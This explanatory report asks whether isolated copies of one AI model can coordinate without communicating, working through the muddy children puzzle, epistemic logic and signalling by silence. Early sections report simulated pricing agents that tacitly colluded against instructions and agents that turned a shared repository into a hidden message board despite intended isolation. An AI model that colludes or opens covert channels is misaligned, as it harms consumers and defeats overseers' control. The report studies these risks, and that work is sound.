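# Whether identical copies of one AI model can coordinate without communicating: the muddy children result and its limits

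## The question and the terms it needs

Coordination without communication is the problem of how agents who cannot exchange messages can still choose actions that fit together. David Hume wrote about it in 1740, and the economist Thomas Schelling and the philosopher David Lewis developed its modern form in the 1960s. They used examples involving people, such as a couple who lose each other in a department store and drivers who must keep to the same side of the road. With artificial intelligence, the agents can also be copies of one program, a case that people never face.

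Suppose a manufacturer and a haulage firm each use a software agent, and both agents run on the same large language model, a program that produces text and can use it to place orders or run other software. The link between the two companies fails. The manufacturer's agent must send a pallet of goods to one of two depots, North or South, and the haulier's agent must send a lorry to one of them. If they pick the same depot, the delivery goes ahead and both firms gain. Otherwise, the lorry returns empty. Neither depot is better, and neither agent can see what the other does in time to change its own choice.

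The question is whether two copies of one AI model, running in separate systems, can coordinate better than chance without communicating. They might, since each can know that the other is the same model and reasons as it does. A famous precedent in logic is the muddy children puzzle, in which children who reason alike all step forward at the same moment, although none has told another what to do.

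### Why people ask

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* that some AI agents at work in the economy already rely on exactly the same model with only minimal adaptation. Silent coordination between such agents could be useful. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ask almost exactly the depot question in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, with robots in mind. A team of robots exploring unknown ground may find its radio link unreliable, too costly or absent when it must decide. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, give the example of search and rescue, where drones and planning software under time pressure may all need to converge on the missing person's last known location.

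The same ability could do harm. Competition law assumes that rival firms decide independently. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) ask whether that can hold when the rivals hand their decisions to the same AI agent. In their simulated markets, agents running on DeepSeek-R1 tended to keep prices above the competitive level, even when instructed not to collude, and left no evidence of an agreement. Joint behaviour can also arise unintentionally. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes simulated financial markets in which language models made correlated mistakes because they shared built-in expectations. Two highly capable models from different companies were more alike in this respect than two weak models from one company.

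The pricing result is weaker evidence about isolated copies than it first appears, because those agents played many rounds and could see each other's prices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines tacit collusion in these terms, as agents settling on a common strategy solely by observing one another's actions. In this report, communication therefore means any passage of information from one agent to another before the second one chooses, whether by a message, a visible price or a file that both can edit. By that definition, the agents in a widely reported incident of July 2026 were also communicating. *PROVE* (2026) recounts that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they turned a shared software repository into a message board. The two agents in the depot case have no such channel.

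### How a copy chooses

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed calculation that applies them to text. Training sets the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. A copy is one running instance of the model. It has the same weights as every other copy, but it has its own input and no access to the other copies' inputs or outputs. A deployment is the setting in which a copy runs, with its own instructions, tools, user and memory. The context is all the text and data the copy has as input when it makes a choice.

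The context usually begins with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the software places before whatever the user types. These instructions can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its weights. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *Speech and Language Processing* that a prompt changes only the context and the resulting activity inside the network. The manufacturer's copy and the haulier's copy therefore differ only because of their contexts and chance.

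Luck comes in because the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one token according to those probabilities. It then adds that token to the context and runs the calculation again. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the context is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. If the software draws "all", the next calculation starts from the longer text, and "the" now has a probability of 0.77. The model chooses a depot in the same way. If it writes out some reasoning first, those tokens are also drawn, and they become part of the context for the final answer. An early difference in the draw can therefore lead two copies to reason differently.

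Temperature controls how randomly the model picks each token. A temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, the probability of the word "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.58, and as T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one.

The analysis of games can ignore tokens. Ballestero and colleagues treat an AI player as a function that takes an input and returns a probability for each option, so two copies are the same function run twice. Suppose both deployments supply the same context, and the function returns 0.7 for North and 0.3 for South. The copies draw independently, so both choose North with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose South with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Their agreement rate, the probability that they give the same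 answer, is 0.58. Identical weights and contexts guarantee identical probabilities, but they guarantee identical choices only when chance plays no part in the choice.

### Matching and differing

Two agents coordinate when their choices fit together in a way that benefits both. Lewis called a situation a coordination problem when there are several ways to do this (*Convention*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2007). If South were closed for repairs, leaving only one way to coordinate, the two firms' agents would have no such problem to solve.

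The depot case is a matching game, in which the players gain by choosing the same option. Each cell in the table gives the manufacturer's gain, then the haulier's.

| | Haulier: North | Haulier: South |
|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer: North** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Manufacturer: South** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now suppose two copies each control a search robot. The robots have no radio link, and each has time to search only one side of a valley. If both go east, nobody searches the west. This is a differing game, in which the players gain by choosing different options.

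| | Robot B: East | Robot B: West |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A: East** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Robot A: West** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A dropped telephone call has the same shape. If both people ring back, both hear the busy tone, and if both wait, nobody talks. (In the encyclopedia's version each would also rather that the other paid for the call, a conflict of interest that the robots do not have.)

The two games are nearly the same, since swapping the names East and West for robot B alone turns the second table into the first. They differ because both players have the same names for the options and can rely on the other having them too. A player who ignores the names and picks at random will succeed half the time in either game. With n options, random choice succeeds with probability 1/n in a matching game and (n − 1)/n in a differing game, so with ten options the chances are 10 and 90 per cent. Ballestero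 and colleagues prove that no player can guarantee itself a better chance against an unknown partner.

By that measure, differing is easier than matching, but for copies matching can be easier. Ballestero and colleagues also prove that two players who use the same function on the same input, with no randomness, get the best possible result in every matching game and the worst possible result in every differing game. Experiments on language models tend to show the same pattern. Whether copies can coordinate therefore depends on which game they are playing.

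### What everyone knows and what is common knowledge

The matching table has two good outcomes, and the numbers favour neither. The haulier's copy should send its lorry to North if it expects the pallet to go there. Where the pallet goes depends on where the manufacturer's copy expects the lorry to go, which depends on where that copy thinks the haulier's copy expects the pallet to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) works through the same regress for a couple, Liz and Robert, who are looking for each other in a four-floor department store. Each would have a decisive reason to go to the second floor if each knew that the other would go there, knew that the other knew this, and so on through any number of levels.

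Logicians have a notation for such levels. Let p stand for some fact and let "agent a knows p" imply that p is true. For a copy the word "knows" is shorthand: p is true, and the copy's training and context together allow it to use p in choosing. Then:

- E p means that everyone in the group knows p. This is mutual knowledge.
- E²p means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, E³p adds one more "everyone knows that", and so on.
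- C p means that p is common knowledge: E p, E²p, E³p and every further level all hold, without end.

The encyclopedia's everyday example is a class whose teacher will be late. Each student has found this out on her own, so E p holds. But each may think she is the only one who has heard, in which case E²p fails. Then one student says aloud that the teacher told him he would be late again. The students learn nothing new about the teacher, but each learns something about what the others know, including what they now know about her. From then on, the fact is common knowledge.

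Private messages do not have the same effect. Suppose that, instead of hearing the remark in class, each student receives a private, truthful note reading "everyone knows that the teacher will be late". Then E²p holds as well, but E³p need not, because no student can tell whether the others received a note. Each further batch of notes could add another level, but no finite number of batches reaches C p.

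In Lewis's account, the endless series of levels follows from a few conditions, so no finite mind has to work through it. Everyone must know about some state of affairs, such as a remark that all hear together, and each must be able to conclude from it that everyone knows about it. The agents must also know that they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information", so that each knows the others can draw the same conclusions from the remark as she does. The encyclopedia calls such agents symmetric reasoners. Copies of one model seem to be an ideal example, at least while their background information is the same. But the shared remark is a separate condition, which having the same weights does not satisfy.

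### The argument

In these terms, the tempting answer to the depot question is a four-line argument. The first two lines are assumptions, and each of the other two is meant to follow from the lines above it.

1. The copies share their reasoning: all of them use the same procedure to get from what they know to what they do.
2. It is common knowledge among the copies that they share their reasoning.
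3. So each copy can work out what the others will do.
4. So the copies can act together without any signal passing between them.

The central idea predates language models. Sinishaw and colleagues trace it to work on superrationality, the view that a player who knows that another player reasons exactly as it does can predict that player's move by reasoning about itself.

Line 3 requires more than lines 1 and 2 provide. You can use a copy's decision procedure to predict its action only if you also know the input to that procedure. Suppose the manufacturer's copy has a maintenance notice in its context that mentions roadworks near South, and the haulier's copy does not. Both run the same procedure, and both may know that they do, but the first now has a reason to prefer North that the second cannot infer. Pure superrationality avoids this problem by assuming that the players are in the same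 position, but separate deployments may or may not be.

Whether the step to line 4 works depends on the game. In the depot case, each copy only needs to predict correctly where the other is going, because it can then go there too. The robots in the valley need one of them to go west, and it doesn't help for each to conclude that the other will do whatever it does itself.

A successful delivery would not prove the argument right either, because copies can match out of habit, without using lines 2 and 3. If the model leans towards whichever option comes first in a list, and both contexts list North first, the pallet and the lorry will usually meet there even if neither copy has any information that the other exists. Ballestero and colleagues built their experiment around this distinction. They first measured how often copies agree when nothing rewards agreement, then how often they agree when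 something does.

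## The muddy children puzzle, step by step

The muddy children succeed by reasoning about one another, not by matching out of habit. Their father calls n children in from play, and k of them have muddy foreheads, where k is at least 1. Each child can see every forehead except their own. The father says, "At least one of you has mud on your forehead." Then he repeatedly asks whether any of them knows if their own forehead is muddy. In each round the children answer yes or no at the same moment, and everyone hears the answers. The children are truthful and reason perfectly, and they say nothing else to each other.

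For the first k − 1 rounds, everyone answers no. In round k, all the muddy children answer yes, and the clean children answer yes one round later. Many tellings leave out that last round, as van Ditmarsch (2026) notes in *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle*. That round does not occur if the father asks only those who know they are muddy to step forward.

### One, two and three muddy children

Call the children Anne, Bill and Cath, and call a round silent if everyone answers no.

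Suppose only Anne is muddy. She sees two clean foreheads, and the father has said that at least one child is muddy, so she knows it must be her. She answers yes in round 1. Bill sees mud on Anne but cannot yet tell whether he is muddy too, so he answers no, and so does Cath. Bill and Cath then infer from Anne's yes that they are clean, because she could not have known she was muddy if she had seen mud on either of them.

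Now suppose Anne and Bill are muddy. Each sees one muddy forehead, and no one answers yes in round 1. Anne then reasons that if she were clean, Bill would have seen no mud and answered yes. He didn't, so she is muddy. Bill reasons the same way, and both answer yes in round 2.

If all three are muddy, Anne again supposes that she is clean. Bill and Cath would then be the only muddy children, and by the argument for two, they would both answer yes in round 2. When nobody answers yes in round 2 either, Anne knows that she is muddy. Bill and Cath reason the same way, so all three answer yes in round 3.

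### The proof for any number

The general proof tracks the children's common knowledge from round to round. The claim is that if the first q − 1 rounds were silent, then before round q it is common knowledge that at least q children are muddy, and the children have learned nothing more from the father or the answers.

For q = 1, the claim just restates what the father said. Suppose it holds for some q. A child who sees j muddy foreheads has two cases to consider: j muddy children in all, if its own forehead is clean, or j + 1, if it is not. When j = q − 1, the children have already excluded the lower number, so this child knows that it is muddy and answers yes. When j is q or more, both cases are still open and the child answers no. (No child can see fewer than q − 1 muddy foreheads, since at least q children are muddy.)

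If exactly q children are muddy, each of them sees q − 1 muddy foreheads and answers yes in round q, while each clean child sees q and answers no. If more than q are muddy, every child sees at least q muddy foreheads, so nobody answers yes. When nobody answers yes in round q, it becomes common knowledge that the number of muddy children is not q and so is at least q + 1, which is the claim for the next round. With k muddy children, nobody answers yes in rounds 1 to k − 1, and all the muddy children answer yes in round k.

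*Common knowledge logic in a higher order proof assistant* (2007) gives a proof of this kind, using software to check each step. Its key lemma derives common knowledge that at least p + 1 children are muddy from common knowledge that at least p are and the fact that all the children know the number is not exactly p. In the puzzle, this step needs the silent round. When Anne, Bill and Cath are all muddy, each can see from the start that the number is not one, but it becomes common knowledge that at least two are muddy only when nobody answers yes in round 1.

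### The puzzle as a set of possible worlds

Logicians usually present the same reasoning as a shrinking set of possibilities. *Reasoning about Knowledge*, a 1995 textbook by Fagin, Halpern, Moses and Vardi, gives the standard account in its second chapter, *A Model for Knowledge*. A possible world is one complete way things might be. An agent knows a fact if it is true in every world the agent considers possible.

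Each world in the puzzle specifies only who is muddy. With three children, a world can be written as three digits, 1 for muddy and 0 for clean, in the order Anne, Bill, Cath, so 101 is the world in which only Bill is clean. There are eight worlds for three children, from 000 to 111, and 2ⁿ for n children. The eight worlds can be drawn as the corners of a cube, where each edge joins two worlds that differ only in whether one child is muddy, and that child is the only one who cannot tell them apart.

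Suppose all three children are muddy, so the actual world is 111.

| Stage | Remaining worlds | Anne considers possible | Bill considers possible | Cath considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | all 8 | 111, 011 | 111, 101 | 111, 110 |
| After he speaks | 7 (all but 000) | 111, 011 | 111, 101 | 111, 110 |
| After a silent round 1 | 4 (111, 110, 101, 011) | 111, 011 | 111, 101 | 111, 110 |
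| After a silent round 2 | 1 (111) | 111 | 111 | 111 |

The last three columns do not change until the final row. Before then, no child learns anything about its own forehead, but what the children can conclude about one another does change, and we can follow this along the edges of the cube. In 111, Anne considers 011 possible. If 011 were the actual world, Bill would consider 001 possible, and if 001 were the actual world, Cath would consider 000 possible.

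The father's statement rules out 000. In 001, Cath would then know that she is muddy and answer yes in round 1. Nobody does, which rules out 001 and, by the same argument about Bill and Anne, 010 and 100. In 011, Bill and Cath would then each have only one possible world left, and they would answer yes in round 2. Nobody does, which rules out 011 and, by the same argument, 101 and 110. Each child now has 111 as the only possible world.

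If only Anne and Bill are muddy, the actual world is 110, and those two answer yes earlier, in round 2. The silence in round 1 rules out 010, which was Anne's alternative, and 100, which was Bill's. Cath can't tell whether the actual world is 110 or 111 until the other two answer yes.

### Why the father has to say it

When two or more children are muddy, every child can see mud, so the father tells them something they all know already, but they still need the announcement to work out whether they are muddy themselves. Aaronson (2015), in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, gives an example with a hundred muddy children and a teacher who first asks the question without announcing anything. However often she asks, nobody stands up. Then she announces that at least one forehead is muddy and starts asking again. Nobody stands for the first 99 rounds, and in the hundredth all the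 children stand.

Without an announcement, the children learn nothing from the repeated questions. In each of the 2ⁿ worlds, every child has two possibilities left, one with its own forehead muddy and one with it clean, so every child answers no in round 1. Because the answers would be the same in every world, they rule out none of them, and the children know no more at the start of round 2 than they did at the start of round 1. The same argument applies to every later round.

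The father's statement provides the starting point for the induction. But *Introduction and Overview*, the textbook's opening chapter, points out that this does not explain what information the children gain. To see what they gain, let p be the fact that at least one child is muddy, and count the levels of "everyone knows p" that hold before he speaks.

With one muddy child, p is true but that child does not know it, so E p fails. With two muddy children, Anne and Bill, everyone can see mud, so E p holds. But Anne thinks she may be clean, in which case Bill would see no mud. She does not know that Bill knows p, so E²p fails. With three muddy children, Anne can see that Bill can see Cath's muddy forehead, so E²p holds. But E³p fails because of the chain from 111 to 000: Anne considers it possible that Bill considers it possible that Cath considers it possible that nobody is muddy.

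| Muddy children | Highest level that holds | Level that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | E p |
| 2 | E p | E²p |
| 3 | E²p | E³p |
| k | Eᵏ⁻¹p | Eᵏp |

The last row follows from counting steps on the cube. Eʲp holds exactly when p is true in every world reachable in j steps, where each step moves between two worlds that some child cannot tell apart. Each step can change at most one forehead from muddy to clean. From a world with k muddy foreheads, k − 1 steps therefore always leave at least one forehead muddy, but k steps can reach the world where everyone is clean.

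So the children are one level short, however many of them are muddy. With a hundred muddy children, the first 99 levels hold and the hundredth does not. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, observe that Eᵏp would be enough for the k muddy children to work out their state, but Eᵏ⁻¹p is not. The father supplies far more than the missing level because he speaks to all the children together, which makes p common knowledge at once, like the remark in class about the late teacher.

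### Announcements that delete worlds

Public announcement logic generalizes this treatment of the father's statement. A true public announcement deletes every world in which it is false and leaves everything else unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2016) gives this rule and stresses that the logic assumes announcements are true and all agents accept them without question. It also states the theorem that announcing a plain fact about the world, such as p, makes that fact common knowledge, which covers the father's statement.

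Let K₁, K₂ and K₃ mean "Anne knows that", "Bill knows that" and "Cath knows that", and let m₁, m₂ and m₃ mean that Anne, Bill and Cath, respectively, are muddy. The logic adds one symbol to this notation, [A], and the formula [A]B means that B is true after a public announcement of A. In a world where A is true, [A]B holds exactly when B is true there after all the worlds where A is false are deleted.

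The father announces p, which is m₁ ∨ m₂ ∨ m₃ ("Anne or Bill or Cath is muddy"). The children then announce something too, although they only answer no. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* treats a round in which nobody steps forward as a public announcement that no child knows whether its own forehead is dirty. Eckhardt and Pym (2024), in *Inferentialist Public Announcement Logic*, write this out as a formula, here called s:

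s = ¬(K₁m₁ ∨ K₁¬m₁) ∧ ¬(K₂m₂ ∨ K₂¬m₂) ∧ ¬(K₃m₃ ∨ K₃¬m₃)

Each bracket covers one child, and the whole formula means that none of Anne, Bill and Cath knows whether she or he is muddy. After the father speaks, s is false in 100, 010 and 001, because the one muddy child in each of these worlds would know. Announcing s deletes those three worlds and leaves four. In 110, Anne and Bill now know their state, so [p][s](K₁m₁ ∧ K₂m₂) is true there. In 111, the children need a second silence before they know, so the formula becomes [p][s][s](K₁m₁ ∧ K₂m₂ ∧ K₃m₃).

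Announcing s a second time has an effect because s is about what the children know, and the first announcement changes that. In 110, s is true when the children announce it and false immediately afterwards, because Anne and Bill learn their own state from hearing it. The puzzling feature of the logic, according to van Ditmarsch (2025), is that announcing a true statement can make it false.

The same paper, *Muddy Waters*, investigates which opening announcements would let every child learn whether they are muddy. With three children, ruling out any single world is enough. The father could rule out only 110, the world in which Cath alone is clean, and all three would eventually learn their state. A more informative announcement can fail. If he ruled out both 000 and 100, which differ only in Anne's forehead, the remaining worlds would still come in pairs that differ only in her forehead. Bill's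 and Cath's answers would be the same in both worlds of a pair, so Anne would never learn whether she is muddy.

The paper also distinguishes hearing that somebody answered yes from hearing who did. The difference does not matter in the ordinary puzzle. But suppose an unusual announcement left only 000, 100 and 110. Cath is clean in all three, so she would always answer yes, and the others would learn nothing from hearing only that somebody had. If they can see who answered yes, they can identify the world, because Bill and Cath answer yes in 000, only Cath does in 100, and Anne and Cath do in 110.

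### Where the puzzle came from

The oldest possible source that van Ditmarsch reports is a footnote in an 1823 edition of Rabelais, which describes a French parlour game called *pince-sans-rire* (pinching without laughing). Each player pinches a neighbour's nose or chin, and anyone who laughs pays a forfeit. Two of the players have secretly blackened their fingers on a burnt cork. The company laughs at the people they have smeared, and each victim thinks the laughter is aimed at the other. The footnote does not spell out the logic of the puzzle.

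Van Ditmarsch went through dozens of puzzle books but found no trace of the puzzle between the 1830s and the 1930s. In Japan it is called Dirac's Riddle, after the physicist Paul Dirac, who visited the country in 1929, and it inspired a Japanese detective novel of 1941. Maurice Kraitchik printed the puzzle in *Mathematical Recreations* in 1942. In his version, three Greek philosophers wake from a nap with paint on their faces and laugh at one another until one of them stops. In 1953, the mathematician J. E. Littlewood moved the scene to a railway carriage with three ladies and extended the argument by induction to any number of ladies.

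Those versions have no rounds. One philosopher works out that his face is black, while the other two, who are just as clever and see just as much, keep laughing. Van Ditmarsch asks why they don't stop too, and in what order the three should stop. The older puzzle has no answer because it is only about knowledge. Once the father asks his question at fixed intervals, the puzzle is also about action, and the muddy children can all act at the same moment.

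A 1958 puzzle book by George Gamow and Marvin Stern included a version with forty unfaithful wives, the first in which the number of "muddy" people could be smaller than the whole group. Researchers began studying the puzzle around 1980. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, analysed a version with wise men with spots on their foreheads, and the logician Jon Barwise published the version with children that Halpern and Moses took up in 1984.

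Halpern and Moses worked in distributed computing, the study of separate computers that work on a common task by exchanging messages. A processor can act only on its own information, much as a child can act only on what it sees and hears, and the designer has to know what the group must know before it can act together. In the muddy children puzzle, Halpern and Moses had, for each level of the hierarchy, a task that a group can perform with Eᵏp but not with Eᵏ⁻¹p. In 1989 Jan Plaza used the puzzle in the paper that founded public announcement logic. The 1995 textbook built its first two chapters around the puzzle, which became the standard example in epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge.

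Variants of the puzzle change what the agents cannot see or how they learn about it. In 1986, Moses, Danny Dolev and Halpern wrote a series of variants about a town of cheating husbands, in which the queen's letters arrive on unknown days or some wives disobey her orders. In number puzzles, two people each hear a different one of two consecutive numbers, and each "I don't know your number" narrows the possibilities, as a silent round does in the muddy children puzzle.

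In a 2013 hat puzzle by Gerhard Woeginger, Santa Claus puts coloured hats on 126 gnomes without telling them which colours he has used. He says only that he has chosen the hats so that every gnome can work out its own colour. A gnome whose colour appeared nowhere else could never do that, so every colour must appear at least twice. Any gnome who sees exactly one hat of some colour must therefore be wearing that colour too, and leaves when the bell first rings.

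### What the proof assumes

The children in the puzzle need much more than mud and a father. The proof uses all of the following assumptions.

- The father is truthful, and the children trust him. Without this, they could not delete the world in which everyone is clean.
- All the children hear him.
- All the children see every forehead but their own. This is why each child has just two worlds to choose between at the start.
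- The children share rounds. They answer at the same moment, and each child knows how many rounds have gone by, since the conclusion it draws from silence depends on the count.
- The answers are visible to everyone, and they are truthful. A silent round deletes worlds only if each child knows that all the others answered no because they did not know.
- The children have perfect logic. In the possible-worlds model, an agent "knows" everything that follows from its information, and a child who could not work out the consequences would have the knowledge in this sense without being able to act on it. The children's shared reasoning enters the proof here: each can predict the others because all of them draw every valid conclusion.
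- All of these things are common knowledge. Strictly, as *Introduction and Overview* explains, k muddy children need k − 1 levels of "everyone knows" for each of them. With three muddy children, suppose Anne considers it possible that Bill considers it possible that Cath did not hear the father. Anne then cannot answer yes in round 3, even if Cath heard every word and Bill knows that she did.

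## What carries information in the puzzle

The children tell one another nothing about mud, so they seem to coordinate without signalling. We can test this by separately changing the three things in the puzzle that could carry information: the father's announcement to the whole group, the answers that every child hears, and the rounds that all the children share. The table shows what two or three muddy children do after each change.

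| What changes | Two muddy children | Three muddy children |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both answer yes in round 2 | All answer yes in round 3 |
| The father tells each child privately | Neither ever answers yes | None ever answers yes |
| No child hears the others' answers | Neither ever answers yes | None ever answers yes |
| The children answer in turn | Only the later one answers yes | Only the last one answers yes |
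| Each child speaks only once it knows, at no set time | Neither ever speaks | None ever speaks |

### A private word from the father

Suppose the father takes each child aside, unnoticed by the others, and says that at least one of the three is muddy. Halpern and Moses remark that this would be no help at all. (It does help a child who is the only muddy one, since that child sees no mud and knows at once.)

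Suppose Anne and Bill are muddy. Anne already knew what the father tells her, and she does not know that he has told Bill. When Bill answers no in round 1, either he sees mud on her, or he sees no mud and does not know there is any. Anne cannot tell which is true in that round or any later one, and Bill has the same problem with her answers.

If Cath is muddy too, Anne again first supposes that she is clean. Bill and Cath would then be the only muddy children and, for all Anne knows, just as unable as the pair above to work out that they are muddy. She expects them to keep answering no whether she is muddy or clean, so she learns nothing when they do.

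Two muddy children can succeed if the father adds, in each private talk, that he has told the others the same fact about the mud. Anne then knows that Bill knows there is mud. If she were clean, he would have answered yes in round 1. He didn't, so she can answer yes in round 2, and Bill can do the same by the same reasoning. Three muddy children would still fail. Anne now knows that the father has told Bill and Cath about the mud, but not that Bill knows he has told Cath. If Anne were clean, Bill could learn something from Cath's answer in round 1 only if he knew the father had told Cath. Each additional muddy child requires another private addition of this kind, whereas one public sentence is enough for any number of children.

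### Answers that nobody else hears

In another variant, the father speaks to everyone, but the children whisper their answers to him. He must also ask his question on a fixed timetable, because otherwise the children could learn the result of each round from whether he asks again. In van Ditmarsch's version, for example, he repeats his request only if nobody has stepped forward.

If the timetable is fixed and the answers are hidden, two muddy children never find out that they are muddy. Anne can work out that Bill will whisper yes in round 1 if she is clean and no if she is muddy, but she can't hear his answer, so in round 2 she knows no more than she did at the start. Three muddy children never find out either, because Anne would need to hear Bill's and Cath's answers to tell whether she is muddy.

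The father's announcement is still common knowledge here, and the children still reason the same way. But Bill's answer depends on Anne's forehead, which she cannot see, so she cannot predict his answer just from knowing how he reasons.

When only one child can hear the other's answers, only that child benefits. If Bill can hear Anne's answers but she cannot hear his, Bill answers yes in round 2 and Anne never does.

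### Silence as a signal

The most important answer in the puzzle is "no", which the children give by standing still in versions where they step forward to say "yes". Computer scientists have studied this way of passing information because it can reduce the number of messages sent. *Null Messages, Information and Coordination* (Nataf, Goren and Moses, 2022) builds on Leslie Lamport's observation that processes with clocks can "convey information by not doing something". Suppose one computer has to tell another whether a value is 0 or 1, and a message takes one time step to arrive. The first computer can send a message if the value is 0 and nothing if it is 1. If no message arrives within that time step, the second computer knows that the value is 1.

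Silence carries information only if a message could have come. Goren and Moses (2018) state in *Silence* that if a sender is certain to send a message at a given time unless some condition holds, and the latest possible delivery time passes without a message, the receiver can infer that the condition holds. In the puzzle, Bill is certain to answer yes in round 1 unless he sees mud. If he doesn't answer yes, Anne can infer that he sees mud, and if Cath is clean, the mud must be on Anne.

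The rule also requires a reliable sender. If the sender may have failed, the receiver learns from silence only that the condition holds or the sender has failed. In the puzzle, if Bill may have fallen asleep, his silence no longer proves to Anne that he sees mud. Goren and Moses show that when at most f senders can fail, the simultaneous silence of f + 1 senders is enough, provided each would have sent a message if the condition did not hold.

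Silence can replace some messages that take many resources to send. Nataf and colleagues describe a network in which a source must inform a distant computer through three intermediaries, and up to two machines may crash. Ordinary messages use 1,001 units of resources. Their protocol conveys the same information with 2 units when nothing fails and the source has the value that the protocol assigns to silence. In that case, the source sends two messages over links that use few resources, and no messages travel over the links that use many. In other, rarer cases, the protocol can use as many as 3,003 units.

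### Answers at different times

The rounds in the puzzle make the children answer at the same time and determine when the absence of a yes gives them information.

To remove the first, let the father ask Anne, then Bill, then Cath, with everyone listening. Suppose Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean. Anne sees mud on Bill and answers no. Bill sees that Cath is clean, so Anne must have seen mud on him, and he answers yes. His yes tells Anne nothing about whether she is muddy, because if she were clean, Bill would have seen no mud and also answered yes.

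With three muddy children answering in turn, Anne and Bill both say no. Cath reasons that if she were clean, Bill could have worked out from Anne's no that he was muddy, and he would have said yes. He said no, so Cath knows she is muddy and says yes. Her answer doesn't help Anne or Bill, because after two noes she would have said yes whether or not they were muddy. Going round the circle again doesn't help them either, so Cath is the only muddy child who ever learns her state, even though all the answers are public and the children reason perfectly.

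The second job is also removed if each child speaks whenever it knows whether it is muddy and otherwise stays quiet. Anne then cannot tell whether Bill is quiet because he sees mud on her or because he has not finished thinking. With two or more muddy children, nobody ever speaks. Nataf and colleagues cite a general result behind this from Chandy and Misra, that in a system with no common clock and no limit on delivery times, information passes between sites only through chains of actual messages.

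Even with the rounds intact, an announcement that arrives at unknown times can keep the children from working out whether they are muddy. Van Ditmarsch adapts one of the 1986 stories about cheating husbands, in which the queen informs her subjects by letter. The father promises each child an envelope with truthful information about the mud but does not say when it will come. All the envelopes arrive before his first question. Anne steps forward if she alone is muddy, but if Bill is muddy too, neither ever does, because each must allow that the other's envelope is still on its way. A deadline would solve the problem. If the father had promised that every envelope would arrive before round 5, a lone muddy child would step forward by round 5 at the latest. If no one stepped forward by then, two muddy children would both do so in round 6.

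Without rounds or deadlines, the children have to send messages. *Asynchronous Muddy Children Puzzle* (Trufaș, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) presents a protocol for this. Each child keeps a number r, starting at 0. Until a child learns that it is clean, it knows that more than r children are muddy. Once it knows it is clean, it sets r to the exact number of muddy children. From time to time, each child sends out its name, its value of r and its status ("muddy", "clean" or "unknown").

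Suppose again that Anne and Bill are muddy and Cath is clean. Anne sends "0, unknown". Bill reasons that Anne knows at least one child is muddy and still can't tell her own state, so she must see mud. He can see that Cath is clean, so the mud must be on him. He sends "1, muddy", where the 1 is the number of muddy foreheads he sees. Anne can also see that Cath is clean, so the muddy forehead Bill sees must be her own. Cath sees that Anne is muddy, so Anne's must be the one muddy forehead Bill sees, and Cath is clean.

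With three muddy children, Anne's message "0, unknown" moves Bill up to 1, but he still doesn't know whether he is muddy, so he sends "1, unknown". From this Cath learns that she is muddy. She sends "2, muddy", and the other two learn that they are muddy too. Trufaș and colleagues prove that from any starting position some sequence of messages leads every child to the right answer.

The numbers in these messages replace the shared count of rounds and carry more information than the count did. In one example with five children, four of them muddy, a muddy child learns that it is muddy by exchanging six messages with the only clean child, while the other three say nothing. The researchers tried to prevent this by including in each message the history of messages its sender had received, but worked out that version only for three children.

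### What isolated copies lose

Suppose three isolated copies of one model, all reasoning perfectly, take the children's places. Each copy's context contains the father's statement and the state of the other two foreheads. A copy that sees two clean foreheads can answer yes without any other information. A copy that sees mud needs the others' answers, which never enter its context. It can work out what the others would answer if it were muddy and if it were clean, but it cannot find out what they did answer.

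The children also keep their reasoning to themselves, but each child sees that the others have not acted and draws a conclusion from that. Isolated copies cannot see whether the others have acted, so they cannot take any step of the reasoning after the first. In Nataf and colleagues' model, a sender that never sends anything at a given time conveys nothing by its silence then. The copies have no chain of messages and informative silences connecting them, which Nataf and colleagues prove is necessary in their model for one process to learn another's starting value.

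Isolated copies therefore cannot use the muddy children's method, and the puzzle does not support the idea that shared reasoning is enough for copies to act together without a signal. But it leaves the depot question open, because the children have to discover a hidden fact, whereas two copies with identical contexts may have nothing to discover about each other and only need to pick the same depot.

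### Channels that do not look like channels

Two agents are isolated, with no channel between them, if acting differently in either one's place could not have changed anything in the other's context before the other chose. By this test, the two depot agents and the two search robots are isolated.

Behaviour that others can observe carries information even when nobody intends it as a message. The children's answers are one example, and prices that rival sellers can see are another. In a 1986 story by Moses, Dolev and Halpern, a queen announces that there are unfaithful husbands, forbids the wives to discuss their own husbands, and orders any wife who discovers that hers is unfaithful to shoot him at midnight. Nothing happens for 39 nights, and on the fortieth there are gunshots. *Cheating Husbands Puzzles*, a set of lecture slides by Bhattacharya on that story, points out that a wife's knowledge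 changes after every silent night "even though there is no explicit communication at all". But the slides also state that every wife can hear every gunshot and that this is common knowledge. If the wives had no way to detect a shooting, they would learn nothing from a quiet night.

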